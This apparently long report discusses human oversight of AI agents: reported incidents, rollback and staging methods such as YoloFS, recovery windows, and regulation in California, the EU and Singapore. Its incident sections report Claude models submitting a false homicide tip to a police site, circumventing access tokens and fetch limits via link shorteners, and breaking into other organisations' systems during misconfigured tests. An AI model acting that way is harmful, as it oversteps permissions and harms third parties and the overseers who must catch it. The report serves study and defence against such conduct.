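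It isn't clear whether Yue got the messages back. Many email services keep deleted messages in a trash folder for a few weeks, so a mistaken deletion is one of an email agent's easier errors to undo, and much easier to undo than a mistaken send.

### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around a fee or access token to reach data, and evaded limits in a tool for fetching web pages by using link-shortening services. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world effects.

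The best-documented case happened on 18 July 2026. Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, it filled in a form saying it might have information about one of them. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to detectives.

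Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip. *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the new cases during a review of its models' activity that had begun in July. The agent was working under full delegation, and for weeks nobody who could have withdrawn the tip knew about it.

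The tip did little harm because it ended up as spam, not because of anything Anthropic did. If a detective had read it and called a victim's family, a correction 81 days later would have repaired very little. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since switched off live web access for its internal evaluations. A similar mistake in those tests therefore can't reach a real website.

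An earlier set of incidents took even longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a group of transcripts that contained a fourth case, from January, which Anthropic didn't find until August.

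Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four cases and no others as serious. The search was possible only because Anthropic had kept the records, and a company that deletes its agents' logs after 30 days could not have searched the ones from January.

### Five degrees of reversibility

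Engineers use "rollback" for several different techniques. Suppose an agent prepares 400 invoices and gets the amounts wrong.

With staging, the invoices remain drafts until a person commits them, so someone who spots the mistake can delete them before any customer sees them. With snapshots, the harness saves a copy of the real system's state before the agent changes it. Restoring the copy corrects the amounts in the company's database but can't recall invoices that have already gone out.

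Delayed execution, a supervisory veto with a longer countdown, covers some of that gap. The mail system accepts the invoices but holds them for, say, ten minutes, during which anyone can cancel them.

Once the invoices have gone out, the company can only compensate. A compensating action offsets the harm with a new action, such as a correction or a refund, rather than restoring the earlier state. It can also go wrong. If a refund request times out and the agent sends it again, the customer may get the money twice, so payment systems usually attach a unique number to each request and ignore repeats.

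Some effects have no remedy. If each invoice also contained another customer's address, nobody could make 400 people forget what they read. Replacing a leaked password protects a company from then on, but it doesn't recover anything a thief has already copied.

| Technique | When someone must find the harm | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Staging | Before the commit | Nothing, if every effect was staged |
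| Snapshot | Before the system deletes the last good copy | Effects outside the copied system; later good work may be lost |
| Delayed execution | Before the delay ends | Nothing, if someone cancels in time |
| Compensating action | While the other party can still accept it | Whatever people did in the meantime |
| None possible | Before the action runs | The whole loss |

Programmers usually rely on version control to undo mistakes, but its snapshots can be incomplete or lost. Git, the most common system, tracks only the files a user selects, and users often exclude the ones that hold passwords. It doesn't cover work that nobody has saved to it yet. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete. These limits make it riskier for auto mode to exempt project edits from review.

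### How YoloFS works

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* also presents YoloFS, a Linux program that combines staging and snapshots for files. It sits between the agent and the ordinary file system. Every command the agent runs has to go through it, so the agent can't use a shell command to get around limits on its built-in tools.

If an agent rewrites a file called "report" and deletes one called "notes", YoloFS leaves both originals unchanged. It saves the new text of the report as staged copy 1 and keeps a map that links "report" to copy 1 and marks "notes" as absent. The agent sees the files as if its changes had been applied to the originals. YoloFS also records each change in a journal.

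After each command, YoloFS puts a marker in the journal as a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. If the next command rewrites the report again, YoloFS creates copy 2 instead of overwriting copy 1. To go back, it replays the journal up to the chosen marker and rebuilds the map, which links the report to copy 1 again. Going back doesn't erase copy 2 or its journal entries, so the agent can return to the later state if going back was a mistake, and the user can inspect what went wrong.

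Staging can't undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS controls reading separately. For each file or folder, the user can allow access, deny it, allow only reading, or have YoloFS ask before any access or before writing. If an agent builds a program whose malicious component tries to read the user's login key, YoloFS pauses the attempt and shows the user which file the program is trying to read. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies access.

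When the task is finished, the user reviews the remaining changes and either commits them to the real files or discards them. The agent can't do either, and it can't change its own access rules. In terms of the four grades, the agent has full delegation over staged copies but needs approval for sensitive reads and one batched approval for the commit.

### Tests with hidden damage

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage, without telling the agent to look out for it. In one task, a code formatter also deleted the project's documentation. Some commands were short scripts that the agent could have read first, while others were compiled programs that it couldn't easily inspect.

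Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks and asked the user in the other. GitHub Copilot's results were the same, though it asked about a different task. Gemini failed 9 tasks and couldn't run the command in the other two. Codex's sandbox stopped the commands, and Codex then asked to run them outside it. Each request named the command but not its hidden effects, so the researchers counted these results as neither successes nor failures.

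With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage and reversed it in 8 of the 11 tasks. In one, it saw that a code-checking tool had deleted two files, judged this unusual, and restored the earlier snapshot. The same model had missed nearly all of this damage when it saw only the command's ordinary output, so giving it a list of effects was enough to change the result. With only 11 tasks, though, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 39% to 94%.

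In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. A deployment script had deleted the source code after copying it, and two other commands had replaced configuration files. Each change seemed to fit the task. YoloFS kept the original files, and the researchers count these cases as correctable by the user, but the experiment had no users, so it didn't test whether people would notice the changes. Changes that look reasonable to an agent may well look reasonable to a tired programmer too, and in the experiments on checking finished work, people caught between 39% and 54% of wrong results.

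The final review is also harder when there are many files to check. The test projects had between 10 and 41 lines of code, so a deleted file was easy to spot. In a separate speed test based on real work on the Linux kernel, the final commit covered more than 100,000 files. YoloFS took only 3.5 seconds longer than the ordinary file system, but no person could read a list of that many files. A reviewer would need a filter to separate routine build files from the few changes that matter, and the filter would miss some of those changes.

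The researchers also ran 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file. Claude Code completed 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it. YoloFS cut the average number of prompts per task from 0.9 to 0.4. Almost all of the reduction came from work inside the project folder, where staging made prompts unnecessary. For files elsewhere, the average fell only from 1.1 to 0.9. Codex also averaged 0.4 prompts and completed every task, so YoloFS's advantage over Codex is its ability to reverse changes.

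An automated script approved every prompt in these tests, so the results measure how often YoloFS interrupts people but not whether people give better answers when a prompt names a file instead of a command. That improvement seems likely, because volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment caught more unsafe requests when the display explained an action's effect.

### Databases and other people's systems

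YoloFS covers only files on the user's computer. It couldn't have restored Yue's emails on a mail server or withdrawn the tip from the police website. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* cites three research systems, Atomix, Cordon and STRATUS, that apply transactions to agents' work with outside tools. Transactions are harder to apply across several services than in one database, because no single system can cancel all of a task's changes together.

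The usual engineering solution is to break the task into steps and prepare a way to undo each one. Suppose an agent reserves stock, creates an order, charges a card and emails the customer. The harness runs the first three steps and records that they can be undone by releasing the stock, cancelling the order and refunding the card. It sends the email last because it can't undo a message that somebody has read. If the charge fails, the harness cancels the order and then releases the stock, working backwards because later steps depend on earlier ones.

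Unlike staging, this arrangement lets other people and programs see the intermediate steps and act on them. If the warehouse ships the order before the harness cancels it, cancelling the record won't bring the parcel back. A remedy can also fail, for instance because the card has expired, and then a person has to sort out the rest.

The order of steps affects how much the company can recover. An agent should first do everything it can stage, then take the actions that have a reliable remedy, and leave irreversible actions until last. It can then ask for approval once, just before the irreversible actions, when a mistake would become permanent. If a task has to begin with an irreversible action, such as sending a customer's medical details to an outside service, the agent has to ask before it starts.

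### The recovery window

Every way of undoing an action expires. A staged change becomes real at the commit, a delayed email goes out, and a new backup eventually overwrites the last good one. Call the time between the action and that expiry the recovery window, W. If D is the detection delay and T is the time it takes to start a restoration, recovery is possible only when

D + T ≤ W

The share of the loss that rollback recovers, r, is therefore at most the share of harmful actions that people find in time multiplied by the share of restorations that work. If a working restoration recovers only part of the loss, r is lower.

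The company with the customer database gives its agent full delegation and would lose $10,000 a week to wrong changes without rollback. It keeps backups for 14 days and needs a day to arrange a restoration, so it has to find a wrong change within 13 days. Someone checks the records once a week, and each check finds half of the remaining errors. The company therefore finds about 71% of the wrong changes in time. If 95% of restorations work fully, r is 68%, and the company still loses about $3,200 a week.

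Now suppose it keeps backups for 35 days. It then finds 96% of the errors in time, r rises to 92%, and the weekly loss falls to about $840. Three more weeks of storage save about $2,400 a week without any change to the agent or the reviewer. The calculation assumes each check has the same chance of finding an error. In practice, an error that escaped one check is probably harder to find than average, so the benefit would be smaller.

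The company could check more often instead, which also limits the damage that builds up before a restoration. Longer storage doesn't help with a refund that a bank will process for only 60 days, or with a delayed email. In such cases the company has to detect errors sooner, and if it can't, it should treat the action as irreversible.

This condition can be demanding. The false tip, with its delay of 81 days, would have needed a recovery window of almost three months, and the January security incident would have needed one of about seven months. Few backups are kept that long, and hardly any other organisation will reverse a transaction so late.

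The company also has to measure how often restoration works. One successful trial proves that restoration is possible but is weak evidence that it is reliable, because a method that fails half the time has an even chance of passing a single trial. By the rule of three, 60 successes in a row put the failure rate below 5% with 95% confidence. A script can run 60 restorations on a copy of a database overnight. The company should repeat the trials whenever the database or the backup system changes.

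A useful test copies the conditions of a real incident. It should include good changes made after the bad one, to check whether a restoration can keep them. The tester should use the agent's own permissions to try to delete the backups, because an agent that can reach them may destroy both the data and the backups. The company can also plant a harmless wrong record and time how long people take to notice it, which measures D directly. Lemkin did not know that his rollback worked until he tried it after the agent had deleted the database.

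## Rules and proposals that tie a grade to evidence

A company that counts its own error-free trials and tests its own backups also decides when to give an agent more freedom. In California, the state makes that decision for driverless cars. Manufacturers need a separate permit for each step from a supervised car to one with no driver inside, and must submit specified evidence to get it. The laws and guidelines for software agents are much vaguer. Most require that a person can step in, but don't specify how reliably that person must catch mistakes.

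### California's permits for driverless cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted its current autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026. Under these rules, a manufacturer tests with a safety driver, then without one, and only then applies to run a commercial service (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

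| Permit | Who can step in | Nearest grade | Evidence for an ordinary car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A test driver in the driver's seat, ready to take over at once | Supervisory veto | Tests under controlled conditions that resemble the intended roads and weather; a safety case |
| Driverless testing | Remote staff | Full delegation, without paying passengers | 50,000 miles of self-driving with a test driver; a safety case |
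| Deployment | Remote staff | Full delegation | Another 50,000 miles without a driver; a safety case; incident records |

Trucks and other heavy vehicles need 500,000 miles at each step, and up to 400,000 of those can be in other states. Vehicles with a top speed of 25 miles per hour or less need 10,000 miles at each step, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary.

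A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the driving system doesn't pose an unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires it to cover equipment faults, unsafe behaviour when nothing is broken, the AI, cybersecurity and daily operations. For driverless cars, it must also include the average and maximum communication delays between the car and its remote assistants. Aurora and Tesla did not give Senator Markey these figures.

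The incident records cover the year before the application. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires reports of collisions, certain braking events and, for driverless cars, immobilisations, in which a car stops in a traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away. Immobilisations are useful to count because they are probably much more common than injuries, so a modest amount of driving can reveal a problem. A car that gets stuck once every 1,000 miles would get stuck about 50 times in 50,000 miles.

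The same 100,000 miles is very weak evidence about injuries. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, a car would have to drive 3.9 million miles without an injury, 39 times the total for both steps, to show that it injures people no more often than human drivers do. A car that injured people ten times as often would still have about a 46% chance of finishing the 100,000 miles without hurting anyone.

The rules also don't require a clean record or set a maximum number of collisions. The DMV grants the deployment permit if the application is complete and the evidence satisfies it that the cars don't pose an unreasonable risk. It can ask for more information and consult outside experts. California therefore specifies how much testing is required but lets officials judge whether the cars are safe enough. Statistical proof of safety would take so many miles that the state probably couldn't have required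 it without keeping driverless cars off the road for years.

The rules are stricter about changes made after the permit is granted. Seven kinds need fresh approval, including a new type of road, a new area, a new vehicle model, longer hours and a maximum speed more than 15 miles per hour higher. For an ordinary car, the manufacturer must also drive another 25,000 test miles. These changes have close counterparts in software, such as a new tool, access to another database or a higher spending limit.

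The list covers a new version of the driving software only if that version includes one of the seven changes. Manufacturers must make updates available when safety requires them. Leaving new models off a similar list for AI agents would be risky, since a new model can behave very differently with the same tools and permissions.

The DMV can also tighten the limits on a manufacturer by reducing the number of cars, the area or the hours of operation, or by requiring the company to put a person back in the car. It can do this immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. The manufacturer gets the restriction lifted by submitting data on how it dealt with the problem. Wang and colleagues found that few agent products have anything similar.

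Since July 2026, makers of cars that can drive themselves without a person ready to take over have had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, with staff who know the car's situation and can immobilise it. Within two minutes of an official's message, they must also direct their fleets to leave or avoid an area. A company could set similar time limits for stopping or redirecting an AI agent and test them with drills. Yue would have failed a 30-second drill because she couldn't stop her email agent from her phone.

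Even with the full set of DMV permits, robotaxi companies must meet separate requirements from the California Public Utilities Commission, according to Inside Global Tech, a legal blog.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, which the Act defines mostly by their use. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally count as high-risk, while one that fixes bugs in a web shop normally wouldn't, no matter how many commands it runs without asking.

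Providers must design each of these systems so that the people overseeing it can understand what it can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. Those people must also be able to ignore, override or reverse the output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. Oversight should be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

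The article requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, their tendency to rely too much on the system. Awareness is a weak remedy, because Manzey and colleagues had warned their students that the software could be wrong, and about a third of the approval group still confirmed the wrong diagnosis.

For most systems, Article 14 doesn't require a particular grade. A company could satisfy much of it with either a veto or per-action approval, and the article sets no minimum catch rate. It does require per-action approval, with a second reviewer, for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera to a list of suspects. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border control. Both reviewers may still confirm a wrong match if they misread the same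 blurred picture.

Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties were to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for the uses that the Act lists, and until August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. A company planning around Article 14 should check for amendments before relying on the original date.

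### Checkpoints in Singapore's guidance

Singapore's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI (2026), from the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority, advises organisations to decide in advance where an agent must stop for human approval. It names four triggers: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits the user has set.

Suppose an agent handles refunds for a shop. It might issue a $20 refund without asking but ask before closing a customer's account, which it can't reverse. It would also ask before issuing a $900 refund if it had never issued one above $50. This is per-action approval for a few actions and full delegation for the rest. The framework lets each organisation decide what counts as high-stakes or unusual, so one shop could require approval for refunds above $50 and another only for those above $5,000, and both would be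 following it.

A conference on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 produced a broader set of principles, with more than 100 contributors from governments, universities and AI companies in 13 countries. The principles recommend a mixture of approval at checkpoints, live monitoring, review in batches and oversight assisted by other AI systems, because nobody can approve every step of a long task. The mixture depends on how risky and reversible each action is.

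Under the principles, developers should also use data on an agent's performance to decide when to relax approval requirements, instead of fixing its freedom in advance. Unlike California's ladder, which applies the same idea with numbers, the principles don't specify how many successful actions are enough or how serious a failure can be before the agent loses its freedom. A company could relax its rules after 300 error-free database changes or after 30,000 and claim to follow the principles either way.

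The principles are more concrete about stopping an agent. The stop control should work outside the agent's reasoning, where the agent can't tamper with it. Operators should also have milder options, such as slowing the agent down or cutting off its access to one system, because they may hesitate to use a button that destroys a day's work. Whoever controls the agent's environment is responsible for halting the agent and reversing its effects. A developer can check most of this with a drill, although the principles set no time limit or success rate.

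OpenAI's Operator, one of the examples the contributors discuss, has three tiers of protection. In the first, it asks the user to confirm actions with real consequences, which is per-action approval. In the second, called "watch mode", the user has to supervise it on sensitive sites such as email, and it pauses if the user leaves the page. This fixes the main weakness of a supervisory veto, which is that it becomes full delegation when nobody is watching. But a user can stay on the page without following what the agent does. In the third, Operator declines some high-risk tasks altogether. None of the four grades covers these refusals, because the user can't override them by giving approval.

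The contributors recognise that approval can become unreliable. They cite warnings from Perplexity and Anthropic about people who approve prompts without reading them, and Google DeepMind research on anticipated attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries. They limit their principles to agents that malfunction or that somebody has misused or compromised, so the controls don't address agents that work exactly as engineered but pursue the wrong goals.

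### Certificates for autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose a digital certificate stating the highest of their five levels at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would apply to one combination of model, prompts, tools and working environment. Other developers and other agents could read it before deciding whether to work with that agent.

An outside body would issue the certificates. Feng and colleagues suggest a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company. The developer would give this body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case". This is modelled on a safety case but argues that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The body would then run its own private tests and either issue the certificate or send the agent back for changes.

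A change to the agent's technical specifications or environment could void the certificate. For instance, adding a tool that can alter a database creates new situations in which the agent ought to ask for approval, so the developer would have to apply again. The new review could be quicker if the change was small. This is stricter than California's list, because a new model would also require renewal. It would also mean a lot of renewals. For example, the model behind the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode changed at least once between March and November 2026.

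Deciding what to test is harder. The evaluation that Feng and colleagues sketch measures the least help an agent needs, but a certificate has to show that the agent won't proceed without the help it is supposed to seek. An agent that could finish every task alone might still deserve a level 3 certificate because it always consults its user first. By the rule of three, showing that it skips fewer than 1% of required consultations takes about 300 trials in which it should consult the user, with no failures. If the harness forces the agent to stop and consult, the certifier can inspect the harness and will need far fewer trials.

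Even a well-tested certificate would limit how independently an agent acts, not how much harm it does. Feng and colleagues suggest that developers could use an autonomy case as one part of a safety case. For example, a developer might argue that an agent is safe in a high-stakes setting because it will consult an expert before acting. The developer would also need evidence of how often the expert catches a bad proposal.

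The table shows how far each rule or proposal goes towards a requirement that somebody could measure.

| Rule or proposal | Force | Grades it mainly affects | What it specifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's permits | Binding | Supervisory veto and full delegation | Measurable thresholds for mileage and response times, but none for accidents |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, for high-risk systems | Any grade with a person who can intervene; per-action approval for biometric matches | A capacity for oversight, plus a minimum of two reviewers for biometric matches |
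| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | Per-action approval at checkpoints | A capacity for oversight |
| Principles from the Singapore conference | Voluntary | All four | A capacity for oversight, and relaxation based on unspecified performance data |
| Operator's three tiers | Company design | Per-action approval and supervisory veto | A capacity for oversight |
| Feng and colleagues' certificates | Proposal | All four | A success threshold that the evaluator chooses, but no limit on harm |

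### Whether to require approval of every action

Anthropic argues that it is too early for governments to mandate particular ways of supervising agents. It objects most clearly to a rule that people must approve every action, which it expects to "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It would prefer regulators to ask whether people can effectively monitor an agent and intervene.

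Part of its case is that users get better results with less involvement. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The staff could have intervened less simply because the model had improved. The figures also measure whether the agent finished the work, not how often it took harmful actions.

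The stronger part of the case against repeated prompts is that people stop reading them. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* says users sometimes tune out repeated prompts, and recommends that they instead approve a plan and step in if necessary while the agent carries it out. Anthropic's experiment with testers supports the claim that people tune out prompts, but it didn't include plans, so it doesn't support the recommendation.

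A defender of mandatory approval can reply that fatigue justifies asking less often rather than dropping the requirement. The law could require approval only for payments above a certain size, permanent deletions and messages to outsiders. People caught far more bad actions in Yan's experiment and in Hossain and colleagues', where the prompts were few and easier to understand. Singapore's four triggers follow this approach, and Anthropic's objection to approving every action barely applies to it.

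Anthropic's evidence also comes mostly from programmers. Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test the result before releasing it. It also says the shift away from approval may be slower, or look different, where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. A hospital regulator would have little reason to copy programmers' habits, because those habits depend on being able to test work and undo mistakes.

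Anthropic's best answer is that even a narrow mandate may force companies to keep the weaker reviewer. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked most of the dangerous commands, while the testers approved most of them. If the law requires human approval, a company might have to keep a check that misses most dangerous commands and would get no credit for a better one. A rule that set a minimum catch rate would avoid this. It could apply to a person, an automated reviewer or both, and an inspector could test compliance by planting harmful requests.

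The same method would make Anthropic's own standard more concrete. Under its wording, a user with a stop button is in some sense "in a position to intervene" even while asleep. An inspector could instead measure what share of planted actions the user stops before they take effect. The agent's own requests for guidance, which Anthropic also counts as a form of oversight, would be harder to check. Anthropic concedes that there is no rigorous, standard way to compare how reliably agents reveal their uncertainty, and that nobody independently verifies the tests companies run on themselves.

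### Whether to build fully autonomous agents

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, mainly because the risk to people grows with an agent's autonomy. Under this prohibition, no test result would qualify an agent for full autonomy, so the proposal specifies neither a measurable threshold nor a capacity for oversight.

Anthropic's usage data suggest that more autonomous actions are not always riskier. Claude scored individual actions by other companies' agents from 1 to 10 for both risk and autonomy. Automated monitoring of computer systems averaged 8.0 for autonomy but 1.1 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Actions that scored high on both were rare, and many of those may have been security tests.

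However, people presumably give agents more freedom where mistakes matter less, which would produce these scores even if autonomy made every task riskier. The relevant comparison is between the same agent doing the same task with and without supervision. In that comparison, the premise is plausible as long as the supervisor prevents more harm than they cause. In the database example, full delegation had the highest expected loss at every level of rollback, even where it was the cheapest arrangement overall.

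Feng and colleagues take a position between the two. They write that the risks of fully autonomous agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They allow exceptions for tasks so complicated that human intervention makes the result worse, and for closed environments, such as simulations, from which the agent can't affect the outside world.

Supporters of a ban can reasonably object to the second exception, because developers can be wrong about whether an environment is closed, as they were in the security tests where Claude broke into other organisations' systems. Developers could also abuse the first exception unless they have to show that people do more harm than good on the task in question.

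The best argument against a ban is that it may produce supervision in name only. A developer can comply by adding an approval button that the user clicks without reading the request. The agent would be about as free as before, but its owner could claim that a person had approved any damage it caused.

Anthropic's standard, applied strictly, would forbid some of what the ban's supporters fear. If an agent emails customers while its user sleeps, nobody is in a position to intervene before the messages arrive. An agent that rewrites a staged copy of a program overnight is just as autonomous, but the user can reject all of its work in the morning.
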